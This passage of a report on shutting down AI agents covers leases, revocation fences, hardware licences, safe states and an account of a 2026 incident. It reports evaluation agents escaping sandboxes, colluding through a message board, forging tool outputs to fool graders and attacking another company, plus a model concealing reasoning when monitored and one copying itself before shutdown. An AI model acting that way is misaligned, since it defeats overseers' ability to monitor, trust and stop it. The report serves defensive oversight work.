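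An operator might instead run a separate service that waits for the lease to lapse and then tells the cloud provider to delete the agent's machine. Expiry triggers the deletion, but the deletion still depends on a command, which Google would have rejected in June 2025 along with all the others. In a true lease, the enforcement point can act without receiving a message.

*A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents* (Metere, 2026) describes a design for supercomputers, where an agent can start a very large simulation with one command. Each process of the simulation runs inside a supervisor, a program that pauses the process when its lease lapses and resumes it when the lease returns. A group of coordinators grants leases only in reply to a signed message from a security device on the machine, reporting that the device is intact. Each message is good for one lease, so an intruder cannot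 reuse an old one. If the device reports tampering, the supervisor kills the process.

In 12 live attacks, some with several coordinators working together, the processes ended up stopped. Metere works for the company that develops the system, so these are the developer's own tests. The supervisor also runs under the user's ordinary account, which makes it easy to install but harder to protect, because Linux normally lets a program send signals to others under the same account, including the signal that resumes a paused process. An operator who expects resistance should therefore put the timer in the hypervisor or in separate hardware. As Metere points out, a lease limits who may act but not what they compute, so a simulation with a valid lease can still produce a wrong result.

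An expired credential stops an agent only when the agent presents it again. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which work continues after the credential is revoked. An agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. The operator then cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the process exit. A worker on another machine later picks up the message and turns the reservation into a purchase, without anyone checking the original token.

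Their remedy is a fence, a check in each service that runs when an effect becomes final and refuses any effect that depends on the withdrawn permission. In their tests, a scheduled effect still went through after cancellation alone, and after the operator withdrew the permission with no fence installed. With the fence in place, the service refused the effect. If a service doesn't answer in time, their protocol reports the result as indeterminate rather than successful. Fences work only at services whose owners install them.

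### The bound on overrun

Suppose the operator decides at noon to stop renewing. In the worst case, the agent received its last renewal a moment earlier. The longest it can go on having effects is

T = L + ε + a

where L is the length of the lease, ε is the largest error in the clocks, and a is the time needed to finish actions already under way when the lease runs out. With a 5-minute lease, clocks that agree to within 2 seconds and actions of up to 40 seconds, the agent's last effect comes no later than 5 minutes and 42 seconds after noon.

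The clock error depends on how the lease's expiry is specified. If it is a time of day, a service whose clock is two minutes slow will accept the lease for two minutes too long. A timer that counts elapsed time is much more accurate, since even a clock that is wrong by 100 parts per million drifts only 0.03 seconds in five minutes. The timer should start when the host requests the renewal, because if it started when the renewal arrived, a renewal delayed ten minutes by network congestion would give the agent ten extra minutes. Metere's design sets the expiry on the machine's own clock, with a safety margin.

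The third term is the hardest to limit. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested the stop controls of six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. None behaved as an operator would expect. Some tool calls took effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled or timed out. In all five frameworks that can pause for human approval before an action, a parallel action could still go ahead during the pause. When Khan ran the frameworks with real models, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. But the tasks were chosen to allow it, and on more natural tasks the models tended to make changes one at a time.

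If an expired lease only triggers a framework's own cancel function, a may therefore have no upper limit. One of the frameworks rejects a timeout on a tool that it cannot cancel, which at least warns the developer. Khan's solution is a gate outside the framework that must admit every effect before it happens. The gate blocked all the violations found in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change, but it works only if no effect can bypass it. If such a gate also checks the lease, a shrinks to the time that already admitted effects take to complete.

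### Choosing the length

A short lease limits the overrun but turns more outages into false stops. Suppose the host renews every minute and, if a renewal fails, keeps retrying every few seconds. Outages of the renewal service last 10 minutes on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that one lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−t/10). When an outage begins, the last renewal is up to a minute old, so a 5-minute lease has between 4 and 5 minutes left. Averaging over that minute gives

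P(false stop) = 10 × (e^(−0.4) − e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.64

For a 30-minute lease the exponents become −2.9 and −3.0, and the answer is about 0.05. The table adds two assumptions, that the service has two outages a month and that the agent sends an email every two seconds:

| Lease | Outages that cause a false stop | False stops per year | Emails the agent may send before expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 64% | 15 | 150 |
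| 10 minutes | 39% | 9 | 300 |
| 30 minutes | 5% | 1.3 | 900 |
| 60 minutes | 0.3% | 0.06 | 1,800 |

Moving from 5 minutes to 30 avoids about 14 interruptions a year but allows up to 25 more minutes of unwanted running and 750 more emails. That seems acceptable for an agent that sends payment reminders, but probably not for one that makes the payments.

An operator can reduce the trade-off by also keeping an ordinary stop command, which works in seconds when the channel is up. The lease then matters only when the command fails, so a long lease has little downside if the main worry is accidents. If the agent may resist, the command is most likely to fail just when the operator needs it, and the operator should choose the lease length as if every stop will take the full lease.

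The exponential assumption also overstates how well long leases protect against outages. Under it, the odds of an outage lasting 2 hours and 40 minutes are about one in nine million, yet Google's largest regions took up to that long to recover in June 2025. A second renewal service with another provider helps more against such outages than a longer lease does. But if either service can renew the lease, the operator has to get both to refuse before the agent stops, and if both must agree, an outage at either one stops it. Metere's coordinators avoid this by voting. With four coordinators, any three can grant a lease, so one faulty coordinator can neither keep the agent running nor halt it.

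### Chips that need a licence

The most ambitious lease would apply to the chips that run AI models. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would block the chip unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where one was required, a valid operating licence. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. The main purpose was to enforce export controls by disabling illegally acquired chips, though Axios has since described the idea as the "proposed ultimate kill switch" for AI.

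The licence could stop agents from below any software they could normally alter. It would also reach copies running an open-weight model, which have no model provider to cut them off. But it couldn't stop one agent without stopping the other work on the same chip, and the agent's scripts and scheduled jobs could keep running without an AI chip. A licence renewed monthly might be good enough for export control, but it could let an agent run for up to a month after it should have stopped.

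CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop hardware that is secure enough. Many of the parts already exist, but their designers did not expect a well-funded owner to attack the chip on the owner's own premises. The report therefore suggested starting with licences in firmware, then making chips that show signs of tampering, and later chips that resist it.

The operating licence remains a proposal, and Congress has since pursued a narrower measure that concerns where chips are. In March, a House committee approved a bill against chip smuggling, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version for the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which would require exported AI chips to have some means of showing whether anyone has diverted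 them. It specifies that nothing in it directs the government to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", and it exempts chips in the United States. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December 2026 to include the Chip Security Act in the defence bill, but it was not yet law.

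Chip makers object that a remote control is itself a weakness. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a 2025 post, NVIDIA's chief security officer calls a kill switch in a chip "a permanent flaw beyond user control" and a gift to hackers, and points out that NVIDIA's processors are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The post cites the precedent of the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws.

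NVIDIA had a commercial reason to write this. Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). The industry also seems less sure of some of its technical objections in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory chip tracking "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who worked on the bill says NVIDIA's representatives told him they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

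The argument about a single point of failure is still good, especially for expiry. An attacker could halt the chips by keeping the licensing service offline until the licences ran out, without breaking into any chip. A fault at the service could do the same by accident, in every data centre at once. Staggered expiry dates and several independent issuers would reduce this risk but not remove it. The comparison with the Clipper Chip is less convincing, because that chip gave access to people's secrets, whereas a licence check only needs to be able to halt the chip. CNAS also proposed an open mechanism, limited mainly to data-centre chips, so most medical scanners would probably not be covered.

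NVIDIA doesn't object to outside control as such. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a paper on legal controls for agents, describes the company's Sentry, a hardware design that monitors agents from outside their host. According to NVIDIA, Sentry can quarantine an agent that tries to leave its boundary within milliseconds. A customer running an agent could use such a device without giving a manufacturer or a foreign government the power to switch off the customer's chips.

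### When stopping is unsafe

A stop can do damage if it comes at the wrong moment. An operator can check what the agent is doing before typing a stop command, but nobody chooses the moment when a lease runs out, so it may stop the agent halfway through a change to a customer database.

Databases handle the simplest case well. A program can group its changes into a transaction, which the database either applies in full or discards. If the agent is terminated halfway, the database discards the unfinished transaction. Pausing the agent can be worse, because a paused program may keep its connection open and its records locked, preventing anyone else from changing them.

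Transactions usually don't extend across companies. Suppose an agent refunds a customer through a payment service and then records the refund in its own database. If the lease expires between the two steps, the database won't show the refund, and whoever resumes the work may pay the customer again. Software can repeat actions even without an expired lease. Khan found that LangGraph, when it resumed after an approval pause, could repeat actions from before the pause. Giving every refund a unique number lets the payment service recognise and ignore the repeat. The gate that checks the lease can also refuse to start any action that needs more time than the lease has left, which forces developers to divide a long database change into short steps that each leave the records usable.

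For physical equipment, "off" may be the most dangerous state. If an agent controls the cooling of a chemical reactor and someone cuts power to the agent's host, the valves may stay where they are while the reactor heats up. Engineers often design equipment so that losing power or signal moves it to a safe state. One spring closes the fuel valve and another opens the cooling valve, much as a lift's brake clamps when its power fails. A flying drone has no safe position to default to, so it needs a simpler controller that can land it without the agent.

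The joint guidance recommends that agents fail safe by default, stop and escalate to a person when uncertain, and keep partial functions when others fail. Someone still has to work out what this means for each process. A prepared safe state involves at least:

- a description of the state by someone who knows the process, covering valve positions, unfinished payments or locked records
- a component outside the agent that can bring the state about without the model, the harness or the network
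- enough stored energy to get there, from a battery or a spring, and a known time limit, which counts towards a in the bound
- a test in which the lease really does run out during normal work
- a rule for who may restart the agent, and after which checks

It is safer to have a separate program with a fixed list of steps clean up before the lease expires than to have the agent do it, even if the program does it less well. Warning the agent a few minutes before expiry so that it can clean up works if the agent cooperates. An agent that resists could use that time to save a copy of itself, as Firestarter did during an orderly shutdown.

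Without a safe state, operators will be reluctant to let the lease expire. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's observation that terminating an agent may be impractical where it would cause large economic losses. An operator facing such losses may keep lengthening the lease until it no longer limits the agent.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Metere's supervisor resumes a process automatically when its lease returns. This suits a simulation, because little in the simulated world changes during the pause. An email agent can probably also resume automatically after a ten-minute outage, if it first checks which invoices customers paid during the outage. After springs have moved a reactor's valves, someone should inspect the reactor before the agent regains control.

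## Who can order a stop, and on what information

Before an operator can send a stop command or let a lease lapse, someone has to notice a problem and decide it justifies a stop. In the summer of 2026, agents at OpenAI left their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping them about three weeks after an alarm first led its staff to the test the agents were taking.

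### OpenAI and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and relied on sandboxes to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and improvised a message board to help each other. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

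The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on 26 August.

| Date | What someone noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet, and around this time an internal team sees forbidden internet access and messages between agents | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | A security tool detects agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
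| 5 July | An alarm goes off after agents overload an internal server | OpenAI takes the server offline, revokes the agents' credentials and blocks the weaknesses it has found |
| 7 July | – | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detects an intruder | Hugging Face cuts off the intruder's access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
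| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual requests involving internal credentials | OpenAI begins stopping the evaluations |
| 20 July | Investigators find evidence linking the agents to Hugging Face | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym from running at all |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

The stop came 54 days after the first breach. In its announcement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity, but did not mention the earlier alarms.

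US Representative Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive that "evaluations were allowed to continue" after the flags of 27 June and 5 July. This is right about June, but in July, by OpenAI's account, the evaluations resumed after about two days of repairs. The difference matters because in July OpenAI interrupted the work, and someone then decided that it was safe to restart.

Rogers's engineers went 14 hours without a diagnosis, whereas the responders in June had traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the internal server as a message board and as a route into the network. Yet on 5 July, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not realise that the message board existed or what it meant. An internal team had also seen signs of it in May, but neither that finding nor the June one reached the people who needed it. OpenAI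 hasn't explained why and says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

Stopping the June run would probably not have been enough to prevent the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from later runs. Those runs found a new way onto the internet within about a day of the restart. An earlier letter from Casar (2026) and other House members asked when OpenAI could have halted the incident and what that would have required. On the published evidence, the best opportunity was the decision to restart on 7 July. OpenAI would only have had to keep its own evaluations switched off until someone had put the May, June and July findings together, which would not have required a special channel.

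OpenAI took ten days after ordering a stop to find everything the order should cover. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model itself. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more version from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. An operator with a less complete inventory could easily take longer.

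Outsiders have checked only part of this account. Two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did, almost all of it between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded its own response, so the dates on which its staff noticed things and made decisions rest on the company's word. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note. They had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read the transcripts.

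The first warning may also have come through another route. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website and suggest that OpenAI knew about the posts by June. He asked the company when it found out and when its board's safety committee first heard of the breaches.

### A separate path for observation

An engineer can use a serial console to read a router's output as well as send it commands. The operator of an AI agent may see only the agent's own reports or a log on a machine the agent can alter.

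OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records. Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 7% of about 1,300 transcripts contained false tool outputs. In these, the transcript showed one command while the agent's machine ran another. The examples the investigators noticed were small, obvious tests, and the falsification was mainly aimed at the program that scored the agents, not at people. But careful forgeries would be harder to find, so Wijk and colleagues could not rule out having missed some.

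OpenAI's more reassuring report says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This fits the investigators' findings if OpenAI means that no agent changed the stored record, since the investigators did not see any agent manage that either. But an intact record could still contain false entries, because the entries described events on machines that the agents had partly taken over.

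An operator therefore has to protect both where a log is stored and where each reading is taken. Suppose the email agent's harness writes a log to storage that the agent cannot reach. If the agent takes over the harness and makes it report 12 emails instead of 1,200, the storage will hold the wrong number. The email service keeps its own count, and a large difference between the two counts is a good reason to stop the agent.

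| Source of information | What the agent would have to alter | What the source misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | Nothing, since it writes the report | Anything it leaves out |
| Harness log in outside storage | The harness | Actions by scripts that bypass the harness |
| Gateway's traffic record | The gateway | The contents of encrypted traffic, and jobs running elsewhere |
| Email service's record | The email service | Changes to the database |

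The alarms in the OpenAI incident came from sources like those in the last two rows. Those of 27 June and 19 July came from OpenAI's tools for monitoring its network and credentials, and the alarm of 5 July followed a server failure. Hugging Face found the intrusion by correlating signals from its own security systems, using a language model to separate them from daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Casar says that none of the agents alerted a human.

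OpenAI's main remedy is to monitor the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works. OpenAI already did this for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not for the evaluations in the incident. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors in its investigation, and they might find an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour harder to detect. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, which nobody did in June.

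Chain-of-thought monitoring is in-band observation because it depends on what the model writes. It can reveal an agent's plans before the agent acts, which a gateway cannot do, but its value may fall as models change. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI disclosed in September that its new GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being monitored. An operator should therefore combine chain-of-thought monitoring with readings from outside the agent. OpenAI is also adding sensors on its machines and more network monitoring.

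### Alarms and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something concerning. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes from receiving the alert to rule out a false alarm. If both steps take the full time, an agent can run for an hour after detection. At Hugging Face, the agents took almost 13 hours to get from running their first command on one machine to administrator access in several parts of the company's systems, so a response within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent much of that.

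More importantly, the new rule would require the evaluation to pause unless someone established that it was harmless. In June, it continued by default because nobody had established that it needed to stop.

This makes sense even if most alarms are false. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, F the cost of a false pause and H the harm from letting a dangerous run continue. If a pause prevents all of the harm, pausing is better on average when

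p > F / (F + H)

If F is $5,000 and H is $1 million, the threshold is about 0.5%, so an alarm with a 1% chance of being real would justify a pause.

Alarms can easily be that weak because dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 runs a day, one of which is dangerous, and it flags 90% of dangerous runs and 0.1% of harmless ones. It will raise about 100 false alarms a day and an average of 0.9 real ones, so about 0.9% of alarms are real. This is still above the threshold, but if staff need 30 minutes to dismiss each alarm, they will spend about 50 hours a day on them. With so few real alarms, staff may also start dismissing them without looking closely, and the default only helps if they have to give a reason for each dismissal.

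OpenAI is working on a system that would terminate an evaluation if the staff on call do not respond, much as a lease stops an agent when nobody renews it. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that the company told two House members its engineers were developing automated shutdown more generally.

Full automation would remove the delay but would also turn every false alarm into a stop. A second monitor would help. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, independently of the first, both would flag the same harmless run only about once a day. If it also catches 90% of dangerous runs, both would flag 81% of them. An operator could stop a run automatically when both monitors raise the alarm and call a person when only one does. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought would probably make many of the same mistakes,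 so the second would be more useful if it watched the network or the agent's credentials.

### Who may stop and who may restart

OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, but its published plan does not name the people or roles. The two decisions need different rules because a mistaken pause usually wastes some hours of computing, while a mistaken restart can let a dangerous agent continue. So it would make sense to let anyone on call pause an agent alone, without first diagnosing the fault. A restart should need a written explanation of each alarm and the approval of someone who does not depend on the agent's results. If OpenAI had required this on 7 July, someone would have had to explain the message board found in June.

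The main objection to letting many people pause an agent is that any of them could do it by mistake or out of malice, and pauses can be expensive. OpenAI said that its later pause in training its newest models caused considerable expense and delayed its research. But that pause lasted much longer than the one an engineer might order at night. The engineer's authority could expire after, say, four hours, and a manager would then have to extend the pause or approve a restart. If nobody is available to decide, the agent should stay paused, provided it is in a safe state.

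A company also has authority to order a stop only within its own systems. Hugging Face could block the intruding agents on 13 July without knowing whose they were. This protected its own systems but couldn't stop the agents, which continued attacking OpenAI's internal network until 19 July. A company that finds someone else's agent in its systems needs a way to contact the operator quickly, and the operator needs someone on duty who can act on the call.

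### Drills

Under the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance, organisations should develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent. OpenAI plans regular automated tests of its sandboxes and detection systems. Both kinds of test are useful, but neither would have covered the decision that went wrong in June, when the alarm worked and the responders found its source.

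A drill of that decision should start with an ambiguous alarm, because staff who are told in the instructions that an agent is dangerous will nearly always stop it. For example, the engineer on call could receive an unexplained report at 3 a.m. that a harmless test agent is scanning the internal network. In a second drill, the engineer would not answer, to test whether the alarm reaches someone else or stops the agent automatically. In a third, a team leader would ask for a restart before anyone had explained the alarm.

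The operator should time each drill from the alarm until someone outside the agent's host confirms that the agent's effects have ended. This should include any time staff spend looking for someone with permission to stop the agent.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. A procedure that fails one time in seven would pass 20 drills in a row about 5% of the time. An operator would need around 300 successful drills in a row to be about 95% confident that the procedure fails less than once in a hundred. Few operators will run that many, so varying the conditions is more useful than repeating the same easy drill.

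### What laws and guidance require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is the most detailed of the new proposals on shutdown. U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, although the copy on Lieu's website is dated 13 July. In August, Lieu called for Congress to pass it this year. It was still pending in the House in early September, according to Reuters.

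The *AI Kill Switch Act* would cover companies that sell access to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, if the companies earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from running
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
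- shut the system down

After a serious incident, the department could order any of these. A company could ask it to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face fines of up to $20 million a day.

The bill doesn't require a channel independent of the AI. Companies would have to report sabotage of a shutdown order as an incident within 15 days, but the bill doesn't require them to design systems that prevent it. The department could add such a requirement when it writes the detailed rules. The bill is stricter about verification. After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department must verify this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

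It is unclear whether the bill would have applied to OpenAI's incident. Its definition of an incident excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were in a structured test when they left their environment. A regulator could reply that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test. Congress could settle that question by limiting the exclusion to effects that stay inside the test environment. OpenAI might also have argued that the bill didn't cover an internal research model, since it defines a covered company as one that makes "such technology" available to others.

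Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. But the article does not specify how the stop order should reach the system, so a button that depends on the agent's own harness might satisfy it. The article also applies only to high-risk uses, such as hiring, so it would not usually cover an agent that answers customers' emails.

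These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms the date. Parliament wanted to allow time for the necessary technical standards to be ready. Those standards could still call for a separate shutdown path.

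The six agencies' joint guidance of May 2026 is not legally binding. It calls for live monitoring and the ability to interrupt an agent during a task, but not for a separate stop channel. Its recommendations on observation go further than those in the other texts. It recommends that organisations prevent agents from writing to logs, have a person review any request to delete logs, and use several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

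Australia also has a standard for its government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. Its introduction calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that an agency can halt an agent quickly and restore the last known safe state. The Digital Transformation Agency also recommends that people watch running agents and intervene when necessary, with clear rules about who makes which decisions. The introduction doesn't mention a separate path for the stop order.

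| Text | Legal force | Requires an ability to stop | Requires an independent stop channel | Independent observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill, pending in early September 2026 | Yes | No, but later rules could | The government verifies that a company has obeyed an order |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes | No, but technical standards could | Requires human oversight, not a separate source of information |
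| Joint guidance of six agencies | Advice | Yes | No | Recommends several independent monitors and protected logs |
| Australian agentic AI standard | Best-practice guidance for government agencies | Yes | Not in its introduction | Recommends continuous monitoring |

A regulator could require the shutdown channel to be independent without prescribing hardware. It could ask an operator to stop a test agent whose harness doesn't respond to any command, while a tester with administrator rights on the agent's host tries to keep it running. A stop button that depends on the harness would fail. A forced power-off through a cloud provider would probably pass if nothing on the host could block it, and so would unplugging a dedicated machine. The test would cost too much to run on every small email agent, but it seems reasonable for agents that administer networks or take tests like ExploitGym.
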